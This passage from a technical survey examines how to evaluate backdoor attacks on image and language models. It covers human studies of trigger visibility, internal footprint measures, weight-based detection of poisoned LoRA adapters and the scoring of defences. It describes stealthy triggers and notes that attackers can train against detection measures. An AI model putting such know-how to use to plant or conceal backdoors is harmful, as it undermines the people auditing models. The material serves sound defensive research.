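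No score reliably marks the point below which a trigger becomes invisible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats an LPIPS above 0.5 as generally perceptible and calls its own triggers, which stay below 0.29, stealthy. By that standard the BadNets patch would be imperceptible, since its LPIPS is less than a hundredth of the threshold. But in experiments by Liu and colleagues, people noticed five patch triggers about 90% of the time, although the triggers' average LPIPS was only between 0.02 and 0.12.

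### The trigger in training and the trigger at test time

Because several attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time, Tajalli and colleagues scored the two separately:

| Attack | PSNR in training | PSNR at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 24.2 dB | 14.9 dB |
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 dB | 18.2 dB |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 dB | 20.9 dB |

For Narcissus, the largest change to any value was 0.063 in training and 0.188 at test time, about three times as large. Tripling a trigger's strength should lower PSNR by about 9.5 dB, which is close to the measured drop.

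A single score would therefore misstate one of the two risks, and an average would describe an image that nobody ever sees.

A careful reviewer of the training data can still notice a false label, even if the trigger is faint. At test time the attacker submits only the image, so there is no label to check.

### What people noticed

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet on people in 2021. They took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and asked 40 participants whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They repeated this for four older attacks, having first explained to the participants how each attack worked. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, so guessing would give 50%:

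| Attack | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG (stripes) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool (reflections) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet was clearly the hardest to spot, but participants still did better than guessing. They flagged 61.4% of the warped signs and only 17.4% of the clean ones, whereas guessing would have made the two rates about equal. Some noticed that a round sign was no longer quite round, or that a straight edge had a slight curve. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% of warped signs that participants missed as not far from guessing and conclude that people can't detect the images, but their results don't support this.

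The study by Liu and colleagues was much larger. They collected 30,369 judgements, mostly from computer science students, on 20 attacks and six image collections. Half of the attacks were backdoors, and the other half fool a network that nobody has poisoned. Different groups of viewers had different material for comparison:

| Material for comparison | Attacked images flagged | WaNet images flagged | Clean images flagged |
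|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 75.9% | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| Three clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| None | 67.9% | 32.6% | 23.7% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. Viewers with no clean images to look at flagged more attacked images than those with three, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. The gap between attacked and clean images was about 50 points for viewers with three clean images and 44 for those with none, so the viewers with none were more suspicious and slightly worse at telling the two apart. This weakens the evidence that Liu and colleagues draw from the attacked images against the idea that attacks escape novices more easily.

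For WaNet, the gap was 23 points when people saw the original image alongside and 5 to 9 points when they didn't, compared with 44 points in Nguyen and Tran's own study. Participants in that study knew what to look for, saw both a warped and an unwarped copy of each sign, and were looking at simple shapes with familiar outlines. Any of these differences could explain the larger gap.

One attack uses an Instagram filter, applied to the whole image, as its trigger. Viewers flagged the filtered images 98.6% of the time when they could see the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they couldn't. The filter changes the image a great deal, but the result looks like an ordinary filtered photograph.

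This also limits what the calculated measures can predict, since all of them compare the image with its original. Liu and colleagues checked how well each measure's ranking of the attacks matched the ranking by human detection. These are the rank correlations without their signs, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Measure | With the original | With three clean images | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
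| l1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| l2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| l∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual hash | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The comparison covers only 23 versions of the attacks, so correlations below about 0.4 could be chance. Correlations were stronger among attacks that spread faint noise over the whole image, and for these LPIPS and PSNR still had correlations of about 0.8 when viewers had only the three clean images. A researcher could reasonably use them to compare two noise triggers, but not to compare a noise trigger with a patch.

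Backdoors that use noise were also easier to see than noise attacks on unpoisoned networks. Viewers noticed 70% to 80% of the backdoored images, compared with roughly 50% to 60% of the others. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the stronger noise required for a network to learn the trigger as a reliable feature. Noise was easier to spot against plain backgrounds, such as a blue sky, than in busy photographs.

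### Newer tests and their baselines

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, hide a trigger in synthetic images generated to enlarge a small training set. They briefed 20 participants on typical triggers and asked them to pick the poisoned image out of five, 200 times for each of three image collections. The average fooling rate was 80.2%.

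That sounds far better than WaNet's 28.0%, but guessing gives 80% in this test and 50% in the other. To compare them, we can calculate how far viewers got from guessing towards a perfect score:

corrected score = (share correct − share correct by guessing) ÷ (1 − share correct by guessing)

For WaNet this is (72 − 50) ÷ 50, or 44%. For the newer attack it is (19.8 − 20) ÷ 80, or about zero, so the participants did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that the trigger is hard to see in generated images. Xiang and colleagues point out that the existing flaws in generated images help to hide it, so it may be easier to see in real photographs.

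*Megatron* (2024), which attacks vision transformers, a type of image network, reports two tests with the clean and poisoned images side by side. Over half of the poisoned images had a similarity score above 4.9 out of 5. When volunteers tried to pick the malicious image from each pair, they were right less than 48% of the time for about half of the images. The second result gives little information about the other half, which could include images that nearly everybody recognised. The average over all images would have been more informative.

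### Designing a test with people

A good test includes clean images from the same dataset and reports how often viewers flag them. This rate varies widely between datasets. In the study by Liu and colleagues, viewers who had no clean reference images flagged 48.8% of clean images from MNIST-M, a set of digits on cluttered coloured backgrounds, but less than 5.5% of those from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The clean images should show different scenes from the triggered ones, unless the test is meant to represent a reviewer who has the originals.

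The test also needs a few questions with obvious answers. Liu and colleagues first tried paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, choosing only those with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers said that about half of the identical pairs and about half of the different pairs were different. Their answers were nearly random, so the researchers abandoned the attempt. Without these pairs, the random answers could have been mistaken for evidence that the triggers were invisible.

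The test should include trained and untrained viewers in separate groups. Trained viewers represent an auditor who suspects a backdoor, and their results show how well the trigger stays hidden during a deliberate search. Untrained viewers represent an annotator or user who comes across a triggered image while doing something else. Ideally, the untrained viewers wouldn't know the test is about tampering, and the evaluator would count how many mention anything odd.

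*IU* (2026) warns that a trigger can seem invisible merely because the image is printed very small, so the paper includes enlarged versions. Evaluators should show images at the size a real reviewer would see, and let viewers zoom in if the reviewer could.

Studies should also give viewers about as much time per image as someone checking a real dataset would have. With three clean images for comparison, viewers in Liu and colleagues' study typically took 66 seconds to check 20 images, or 3.3 seconds each. At that speed, one person would need about 46 hours to check the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

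The result of such a check would also be hard to use. Suppose 150 images contain a patch, and the reviewer flags 89% of these and 12.5% of the clean images, the rates that Liu and colleagues measured:

flagged and poisoned: 150 × 0.89 ≈ 134

flagged but clean: 49,850 × 0.125 ≈ 6,200

Only about 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned, but a reviewer who saw the same patch in the same corner for the tenth time would probably realise what it was. Tests that ask about one image at a time don't measure this effect of repetition, so they may underestimate how easily people would find a fixed trigger. They may be more informative about triggers that vary from image to image.

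A test of whether people notice the trigger should use many different images for each attack. If it uses only a few, even thousands of answers will mostly measure how noticeable the trigger is in those particular images.

### Fluency and meaning in text

For text, the most common automatic measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each word after the words before it:

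perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per word)

A rare word in the middle of a sentence usually raises the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Researchers also count grammar errors with a checking program and use BERTScore to estimate how close the altered sentence's meaning is to the original.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, combined these measures with human ratings. Three people read 40 poisoned texts mixed with 160 clean ones and judged whether a machine or a person had written each. Their macro-F1 score is high if they told the two groups apart, and guessing would give roughly 45% to 50%. These are the results for the film reviews in SST-2:

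| Text | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Similarity | Raters' macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 235.3 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Rare word inserted | 478.2 | 2.5 | 94.7 | 81.2% |
| Rare syntax | 232.4 | 4.4 | 68.1 | 65.3% |
| Synonyms, no trigger | 213.3 | 2.0 | 88.5 | 56.7% |

The inserted word kept the meaning best but was also the easiest for people to spot. An evaluator can therefore use similarity to judge whether the text's true label is probably unchanged, but not whether a reader will notice anything unusual.

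Perplexity did not reveal the problems with text containing the syntax trigger, which scored slightly better than clean text despite having more than twice as many grammar errors. The trigger changed one review from "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" to "when you were an hour, it was a success", which makes no sense even though each word follows plausibly from the last.

A trigger with low perplexity may still be noticeable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP*, had a language model continue each text and used the added sentence as the trigger. On the offensive-language dataset OLID, this lowered the average perplexity from 2,270 to 302. Real posts are full of slang and misspellings, so unusually smooth text could look suspicious. It is therefore better to compare the whole range of scores with that of clean text, using the same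 language model for both. Clean SST-2 reviews had an average perplexity of 359 in this study and 235 in the one by Gan and colleagues, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

The results also depend on what raters are asked. Gan and colleagues asked whether a machine had written the text, and a reader could answer "a person" while still finding an inserted "bb" very odd. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) instead asked 34 students to pick the triggered text out of five, judging by how natural it seemed. They picked correctly 97.1% of the time for one backdoor whose trigger was a sentence, but did worse than guessing on two backdoors triggered by a text's topic. Each student answered one question per backdoor, so 97.1% means 33 of 34 students spotted the same text. Other texts with the same trigger might have been harder to spot.

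### Who looks, and when

All these tests assume that someone looks at the data. This is realistic for a hospital that labels a few thousand scans by hand, but not for a language model trained on text from the web. The agents of Hu and colleagues learned from about 100 billion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need more than 500 years to read that much. A string of ten strange punctuation marks is easy to see on a page, but it can go unnoticed in a corpus that nobody reads. Automated filters are then a greater obstacle to the attacker than human readers.

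People who download a finished model usually never see its training data, so how the poisoned samples look doesn't matter to them. How the triggered input looks may still matter. A moderator might look at an uploaded photograph, but a car's computer processes its camera images without showing them to anyone. Passers-by could see a sticker on a road sign, but they would have little reason to connect it with a backdoor.

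The attack by Gan and colleagues needs no trigger at test time, because the poisoned training texts make the model misclassify one sentence that the attacker chose in advance. A person who inspects that sentence will find nothing wrong with it, so only someone who reads the training data could notice the attack.

An evaluator should therefore specify who might look, what they would see and how much time they would have, and then test that situation. If an agent reads a trigger in a server log, the person might be an engineer searching the log after an incident, when the malicious command has already run.

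## Measuring traces inside the model

An invisible trigger must still change the model's output. BppAttack typically changes each value in an image by about 1% of the colour scale, yet the backdoored network gives the image a different label. Some part of the network must respond strongly to this small change, and an evaluator with access to the network can look for that response. Xu and colleagues suggest that invisible triggers can leave even clearer traces than visible ones, because a trigger that changes the pixels less has to rely on more influential features.

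Tajalli and colleagues tested how these traces relate to the trigger's visibility by comparing the changes attacks make to the input, the internal representations (feature space) and the weights (parameter space). They tested ten attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, BppAttack, Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend, Narcissus, Grond, DFBA and DFST, whose trigger is a style filter. They used four image datasets, two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT-Small).

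The main analysis covers only ResNet18, in 76 configurations. Nine attacks, each tested at two poisoning rates on four datasets, account for 72 of them, and DFBA, which needs no poisoned data, adds one per dataset.

### Measures of internal representations

An image's representation is the list of activations it produces in the layer just before the output. In ResNet18, this list has 512 numbers. If the representations of poisoned images form a separate group, the backdoor has left a trace in the model.

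The silhouette score treats clean and poisoned images as two groups and compares distances within and between them:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is an image's average distance to the other images in its group, and b is its average distance to the images in the other group. With a = 2 and b = 6, the score is 0.67. An average score near zero means the groups overlap. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.51 with 5% of the data poisoned, and Adap-Patch scored 0.05 with 0.3% poisoned.

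The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For single numbers, the evaluator sorts both lists, pairs them up and takes the root mean square of the gaps, so the distance between 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 is 3. For longer representations, the sliced version projects the points onto many lines and combines the results. Random lines often miss the relevant differences, so a reliable estimate can take 1,000 to 10,000 of them. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, instead used one line per class, given by the weights with which the network computes that class's score:

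distance = √(average over classes of (distance along that class's line)²)

Tajalli and colleagues added a class-specific Davies-Bouldin index (CDBI). For each original class of the poisoned images, it compares their group with the clean images of the target class:

index = (spread of the clean group + spread of the poisoned group) ÷ distance between their centres

The index for two groups is the sum of their spreads divided by the distance between their centres, where a group's spread is the average distance of its points from its centre. The CDBI averages this index over the original classes. With spreads of 2 and 1, the index is 0.5 if the centres are 6 apart and 3 if they are 1 apart, so a higher value means more overlap and a smaller footprint. The CDBI is useful for attacks like WaNet, whose poisoned images formed subgroups by original class, because the silhouette score treats these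 subgroups as one scattered group even if each lies close to the target class.

The silhouette score and the CDBI use poisoned training images, while the sliced distance uses triggered test images, so an attack can appear stealthy by one measure but not another. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adap-Patch had a very low silhouette score, but its sliced distance was 1.91, the same as for BppAttack at 5%. The attack would therefore be hard to find by grouping the training data, but its triggered inputs might still stand out when the model is in use. Clean-label attacks also have an advantage on the two training-data measures, since their poisoned images would probably overlap with the target class even if the network ignored the trigger.

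Both training-data measures also depend on t-SNE, which draws the representations as a two-dimensional map but doesn't preserve distances. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by CDBI on the map and again on the original representations. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100, but 0.84 on Imagenette.

### Measures of the weights

A convolutional network consists of layers of channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel that detects a small trigger must be unusually sensitive. They calculated an upper bound on how much a channel can amplify a change in the input, called the upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC):

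UCLC = size of the channel's weights × product of the largest amplification in each earlier layer

Suppose two earlier layers can amplify a change by factors of up to 3 and 2, and the channel's weights have size 1.5. The bound on the total amplification is then 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, so a trigger with an l2 size of 0.53, like BppAttack's on CIFAR-10, can change the channel's output by at most about 4.8. The calculation uses only the weights, but a high bound doesn't show that the channel responds to the trigger.

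The trigger-activated change (TAC) measures that response directly:

TAC = average over images of the size of (channel's output with the trigger − output without it)

On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, the TAC was 3.9 for BadNets and 10.7 for WaNet. The network thus responded much more strongly to WaNet's trigger, although that trigger was less visible and had half the l2 size of the BadNets patch.

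Zheng and colleagues found that the two measures were strongly correlated across the channels of a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor. Most channels with an extreme TAC also had an abnormally high UCLC. But the measures don't necessarily rank attacks in the same order. When Tajalli and colleagues compared whole models, pooling all four datasets, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.05.

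They therefore combined the two in the TAC–UCLC product (TUP):

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model ÷ TAC in a clean model) × UCLC

If the trigger changes a channel's output by 6 in the backdoored model and by 2 in the clean one, and the channel's UCLC is 3, its TUP is (6 / 2) × 3 = 9. Dividing by the clean model's TAC corrects for trigger size, since a large trigger changes any network's activations.

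The reported TUP is an average over the channels of the last convolutional layer, so it can hide a backdoor concentrated in one channel. DFBA uses a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, its TAC was 413, far above every other attack's, but its TUP was 10.2, below the 16.2 for BadNets. In a layer with 512 channels, one channel with a TUP of 4,000 would add only about 8 to the average.

A score from one training run can also mislead. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with new seeds, UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, and the UCLC rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of −0.07. TUP varied by about 7% and gave the same ranking every time.

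### How far the measures agree

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether one measure could replace another. They oriented all the measures so that a higher value meant a larger footprint, then calculated rank correlations between pairs of measures across the configurations. A negative correlation means that two measures tend to rank the configurations in opposite orders. The intervals below apply to the pooled results.

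| Measures compared | Average within each dataset | All datasets pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Representations with representations | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Weights with weights | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Input with representations | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Input with weights | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
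| Representations with weights | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

A small change to the image is therefore not evidence of a small footprint inside the network. The evidence that making a trigger less visible enlarges its internal footprint is weaker, because the correlations are negative but both intervals include zero. The intervals are wide because there are only ten attacks, and configurations of the same attack are not independent.

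Measures within each group agree partly because several are calculated from one another. Removing PSNR, CDBI and TUP reduced the gap between the average correlation within groups and the average across groups from 0.50 to 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.52).

The strongest disagreement between groups, which is between l1 and TUP, may also result partly from how TUP is defined. Its denominator is the clean model's TAC, which a larger trigger usually raises. On CIFAR-10 at 5%, DFST changed the image about 20 times as much as BppAttack, measured by l1. DFST's TUP was 3.7 and BppAttack's was 21.0, although their TACs were much closer, at 6.4 and 8.5.

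### A different winner on each measure

Tajalli and colleagues also ranked the configurations within each dataset and averaged the ranks for each attack. On this scale, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest:

| Attack | Input | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
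| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack had the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the weights. Grond was the most balanced, but its input footprint was close to the middle of the range. The ranks are relative, so adding or removing attacks would change them.

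### A failed backdoor also looks quiet

If a network hasn't learned the trigger, triggered images produce nearly the same activations as clean ones. The footprint is then small because there is almost no backdoor to find. BppAttack shows how misleading this can be:

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR | Sliced distance | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 98.4% | 1.36 | 32.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.05 | 10.6 |
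| Imagenette | 5% | 73.6% | 1.34 | 59.2 |
| Imagenette | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The attacks at 0.3% would look very stealthy without the ASR column. The silhouette score was less affected on Tiny-ImageNet, falling only from 0.43 to 0.35, possibly because it uses training images, whose false labels a network can memorise without learning the trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed backdoors had distorted their results by repeating the ranking without the configurations whose ASR was below 60%, which left 61 of the 76, and again without those below 80%, which left 51. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints. At the 60% limit, the negative correlation between input and weight measures strengthened slightly, from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed backdoors can't explain the lack of agreement between the two kinds of measure.

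However, two of the three winners had lost most of their configurations:

| Attack | All | ASR of at least 60% | ASR of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| BppAttack | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Grond | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Adap-Patch | 8 | 2 | 1 |

At the stricter limit, Adap-Patch's win was based on one model, trained on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues therefore retrained Adap-Patch and Grond 14 more times each in their one remaining setting, using three target classes. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models had an ASR of at least 80%. The researchers compared these models with 28 others backdoored with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack. Every Adap-Patch model had a smaller footprint than all 28 by the silhouette score and CDBI, and every Grond model had a smaller footprint than all 28 by UCLC and TUP. The ranges overlapped for sliced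 distance and TAC.

The retraining shows that the small footprints were not due to chance, but the comparison left out Narcissus, so it doesn't show that Adap-Patch leaves the smallest footprint in the representations. In the original results for CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, Narcissus had a higher ASR than Adap-Patch (98.9% against 92.2%) and did slightly better on all three representation measures. Narcissus's average was worse because it also included four other configurations, some with much larger footprints. A fairer ranking would compare two attacks only on settings where both succeeded.

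A cut-off also can't remove the confound completely, because footprints can still grow with the ASR above it. Across five WaNet models that differed only in their seeds, the ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 for the two weakest backdoors and 8.9 to 9.6 for the others. Plotting footprint against ASR, as Tajalli and colleagues also did, shows this relationship better than a cut-off. In the input, BppAttack and DFBA combined very small footprints with an ASR near 100%, but in the representations and weights, the smallest footprints came with a lower ASR.

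### What the evaluator has to know, and what an attacker can optimise

UCLC is the only one of these measures that can be computed from the weights alone. The others need clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned training images, and TUP also needs a clean model. These other measures suit a researcher who planted the backdoor, but not someone checking a downloaded model for one.

An attacker who knows a measure can also train against it. Doan and colleagues introduced their version of the sliced distance as part of an attack that adjusts the trigger to keep the distance small. Grond's low UCLC score is partly a result of its training, which repeatedly weakens channels with a high UCLC.

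Grond's low UCLC scores may themselves be a sign of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet18 had a UCLC of 6.1, while the 15 Grond models scored 3.4 to 4.6. If a footprint is any difference from a clean model, an unusually low value should count as one, although Tajalli and colleagues treat lower values as smaller footprints. Testing several clean models would show whether Grond's scores fall outside the normal range.

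UCLC and TAC are defined for the channels of convolutional networks, so Tajalli and colleagues didn't apply them to the vision transformer. They did measure its representations, but the resulting ranking of attacks agreed only weakly with the ranking for ResNet18, partly because WaNet and BppAttack mostly failed on the transformer.

### Weight measures for language models

Recent work has also looked for traces in the weights of language models. Much of it is on LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that people share online and add to an existing model.

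Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response should dominate an adapter's changes. They broke each change into independent directions, whose strengths are called singular values, and calculated the share of the strongest:

concentration = largest singular value ÷ sum of all singular values

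Concentration is the strongest direction's share of the total strength. If 16 directions are equally strong, it is about 6%. If one has strength 8 and the other 15 each have strength 0.5, it is 52%. This and four other statistics, computed for each of four weight matrices in one attention layer, give 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters correctly sorted 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones, for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

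With only 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test also used the same two triggers as the training set, so it doesn't show that the method would recognise a different attack. The most informative statistic differed between models, and each model family needed its own classifier.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a weight measure can detect poisoning well in one model and poorly in another. Lelle poisoned adapters that detect malicious prompts and measured how much the size of the weight changes varied across the model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this statistic was higher for every poisoned adapter than for every clean one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a random poisoned adapter scored higher than a random clean one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The random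 seed affected the larger model's statistic more than the poisoning did.

The poor result wasn't due to failed backdoors, because the 7-billion-parameter adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had an average ASR of 96%. Their average statistic was still the same as the clean adapters'. In the smaller model, adapters trained on 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples had an ASR of 0% to 2% but scored above all the clean ones. The statistic therefore seems to respond to poisoned training data even when no backdoor has formed. The normal range is also uncertain, because there were only four clean adapters for each model.

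### Activity inside language models

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention each head in a language model gives to the trigger. In backdoored models, the most focused 1% of heads gave far more weight to trigger words than to other words, while clean models showed no such difference. Like TAC, this measure requires the trigger.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding the trigger to harmful prompts in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat moved their representations towards those of harmless prompts in the middle layers. Comparing the same harmful prompts with and without the trigger would show this shift, but an evaluator who compared triggered prompts only with harmless ones might see little separation.

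Researchers can also measure the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model continue English text in French. Classifiers trained to recognise the language from the model's activations still identified it as English through the middle and late layers. The last layer converted the trigger's signal into French words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that triggers of this kind use some of the same attention heads as ordinary language processing, so a search for unusual components might miss them.

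To avoid relying on correlations, an evaluator can change a component and measure the ASR again. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that making one attention head in a critical layer spread its attention evenly cut the ASR by 38% to 60%. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same kind of language-switching backdoor, suppressing selected internal features stopped the triggered switch. Activating trigger-related features made the model switch languages, mainly to French, without the trigger.

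Lelle's results show why such tests are useful, since the largest change in the weights was evidently not a reliable guide to where the backdoor worked. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoning changed the gate projections more than any other group of weight matrices. Replacing their effect over four layers with that of a clean adapter cut the ASR from 73% to as low as 10%. Doing the same for the down projections, which had changed less, cut it to as low as 3% and had a large effect in more of the tested layer ranges. The test used one poisoned adapter and 30 prompts, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

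## Scoring an attack against automated defences

Most measures of a backdoor's internal footprint require the trigger or the poisoned data, which a real defender rarely has. An automated defence has to work without them. To score an attack against a defence, the evaluator plants a backdoor, runs the defence and records what it finds or removes. The right scores depend on the defence's task:

| Task | What the defence examines | Main scores | Cost to report |
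|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned samples | Training data | True and false positive rates, ASR after retraining | Clean samples deleted |
| Flag triggered inputs | Each input during use | True and false positive rates, ASR over all triggered inputs | Clean inputs rejected |
| Judge a whole model | A finished model | True and false positive rates, area under the curve | Clean models rejected |
| Remove the backdoor | A finished model | Post-defence ASR | Accuracy lost |

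The first three tasks share two basic rates:

true positive rate = poisoned items flagged ÷ all poisoned items

false positive rate = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

Here an item is a training sample, an input or a model, and "poisoned" covers triggered inputs and backdoored models too.

When the task is to find poisoned samples, these rates don't show whether the defence worked, because an attack may need only some of its samples. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor and 100 were not. If the attacker had used 500, a filter with a true positive rate of 50% would have left 250, and the backdoor would probably still have formed. One with a rate of 90% would have left only 50. The evaluator therefore has to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the ASR again.

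For a defence that flags inputs during use, the ASR depends on whether the evaluator divides by all triggered inputs or only those that get past the defence. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of triggered inputs and the backdoor works on 95% of the rest. The post-defence ASR is 95% of the inputs that get through, but 9.5% of all triggered inputs. The second figure better describes what the attacker achieves. The evaluator should also report how many clean inputs the filter rejects, since a filter that rejected everything would reduce the ASR to zero.

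### Judging whole models when backdoors are rare

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a company uses it to check 100,000 downloaded models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor:

backdoored and flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

clean but flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2%

The alarms are still useful for choosing which models to examine further, because a flagged model is about 19 times as likely to have a backdoor as one picked at random. But a company that rejected every flagged model would lose about 50 clean models for each backdoored one it caught. If half the models in a test set had backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a good result on such a test set can be misleading.

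If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would require testing more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

Most detectors give each model a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the backdoored model has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that can't separate the two groups and 1 for a perfect one.

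The AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in practice. Suppose detector A gives 90% of backdoored models a higher score than any clean model, and can't tell the other 10% from clean ones. Detector B gives 90% of clean models a lower score than any backdoored model, and can't tell the other 10% from backdoored ones. Both have the same AUC:

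0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Detector A could find 90 of the 100 backdoors among the company's 100,000 models without a false alarm, while detector B would also have to flag about 9,000 clean models to find as many. Evaluators should therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, as well as the AUC.

### Scoring a repair

After an attempt to remove a backdoor, the evaluator measures the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy again. A sensible target for the ASR is the rate that a clean reference model gets on the same triggered inputs. The test for attack success also matters, because exact matching can miss a reworded payload and make the backdoor appear to have been removed.

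Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a score called Fidelity that combines the two measures:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair that leaves the ASR at 19% and doesn't affect accuracy also scores 0.81. A hospital might prefer the second repair and a bank the first, so the score can't replace the separate figures for ASR and accuracy.

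For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1 and only the loss of accuracy counts. This penalises defences that damage clean models, but it also gives full marks to a defence that leaves them unchanged. In TrojAI's competition to repair language models, the best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors. A program that changed nothing would have scored 0 on those 12 and 1 on the other nine, for an average of 0.43. The best entry was only slightly better.

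The entry that left the lowest ASR, 40.5%, cut the models' average score on MMLU to 25%, which is what guessing would give on this general-knowledge test with four options per question. Its Fidelity was 0.30, lower than for leaving the models alone, which seems right for a repair that ruined them.

### Competitions with hidden models

Researchers who test their own detector on their own backdoors can adjust it, even unintentionally, until it works. Competitions reduce this problem by testing detectors on models the entrants have never seen.

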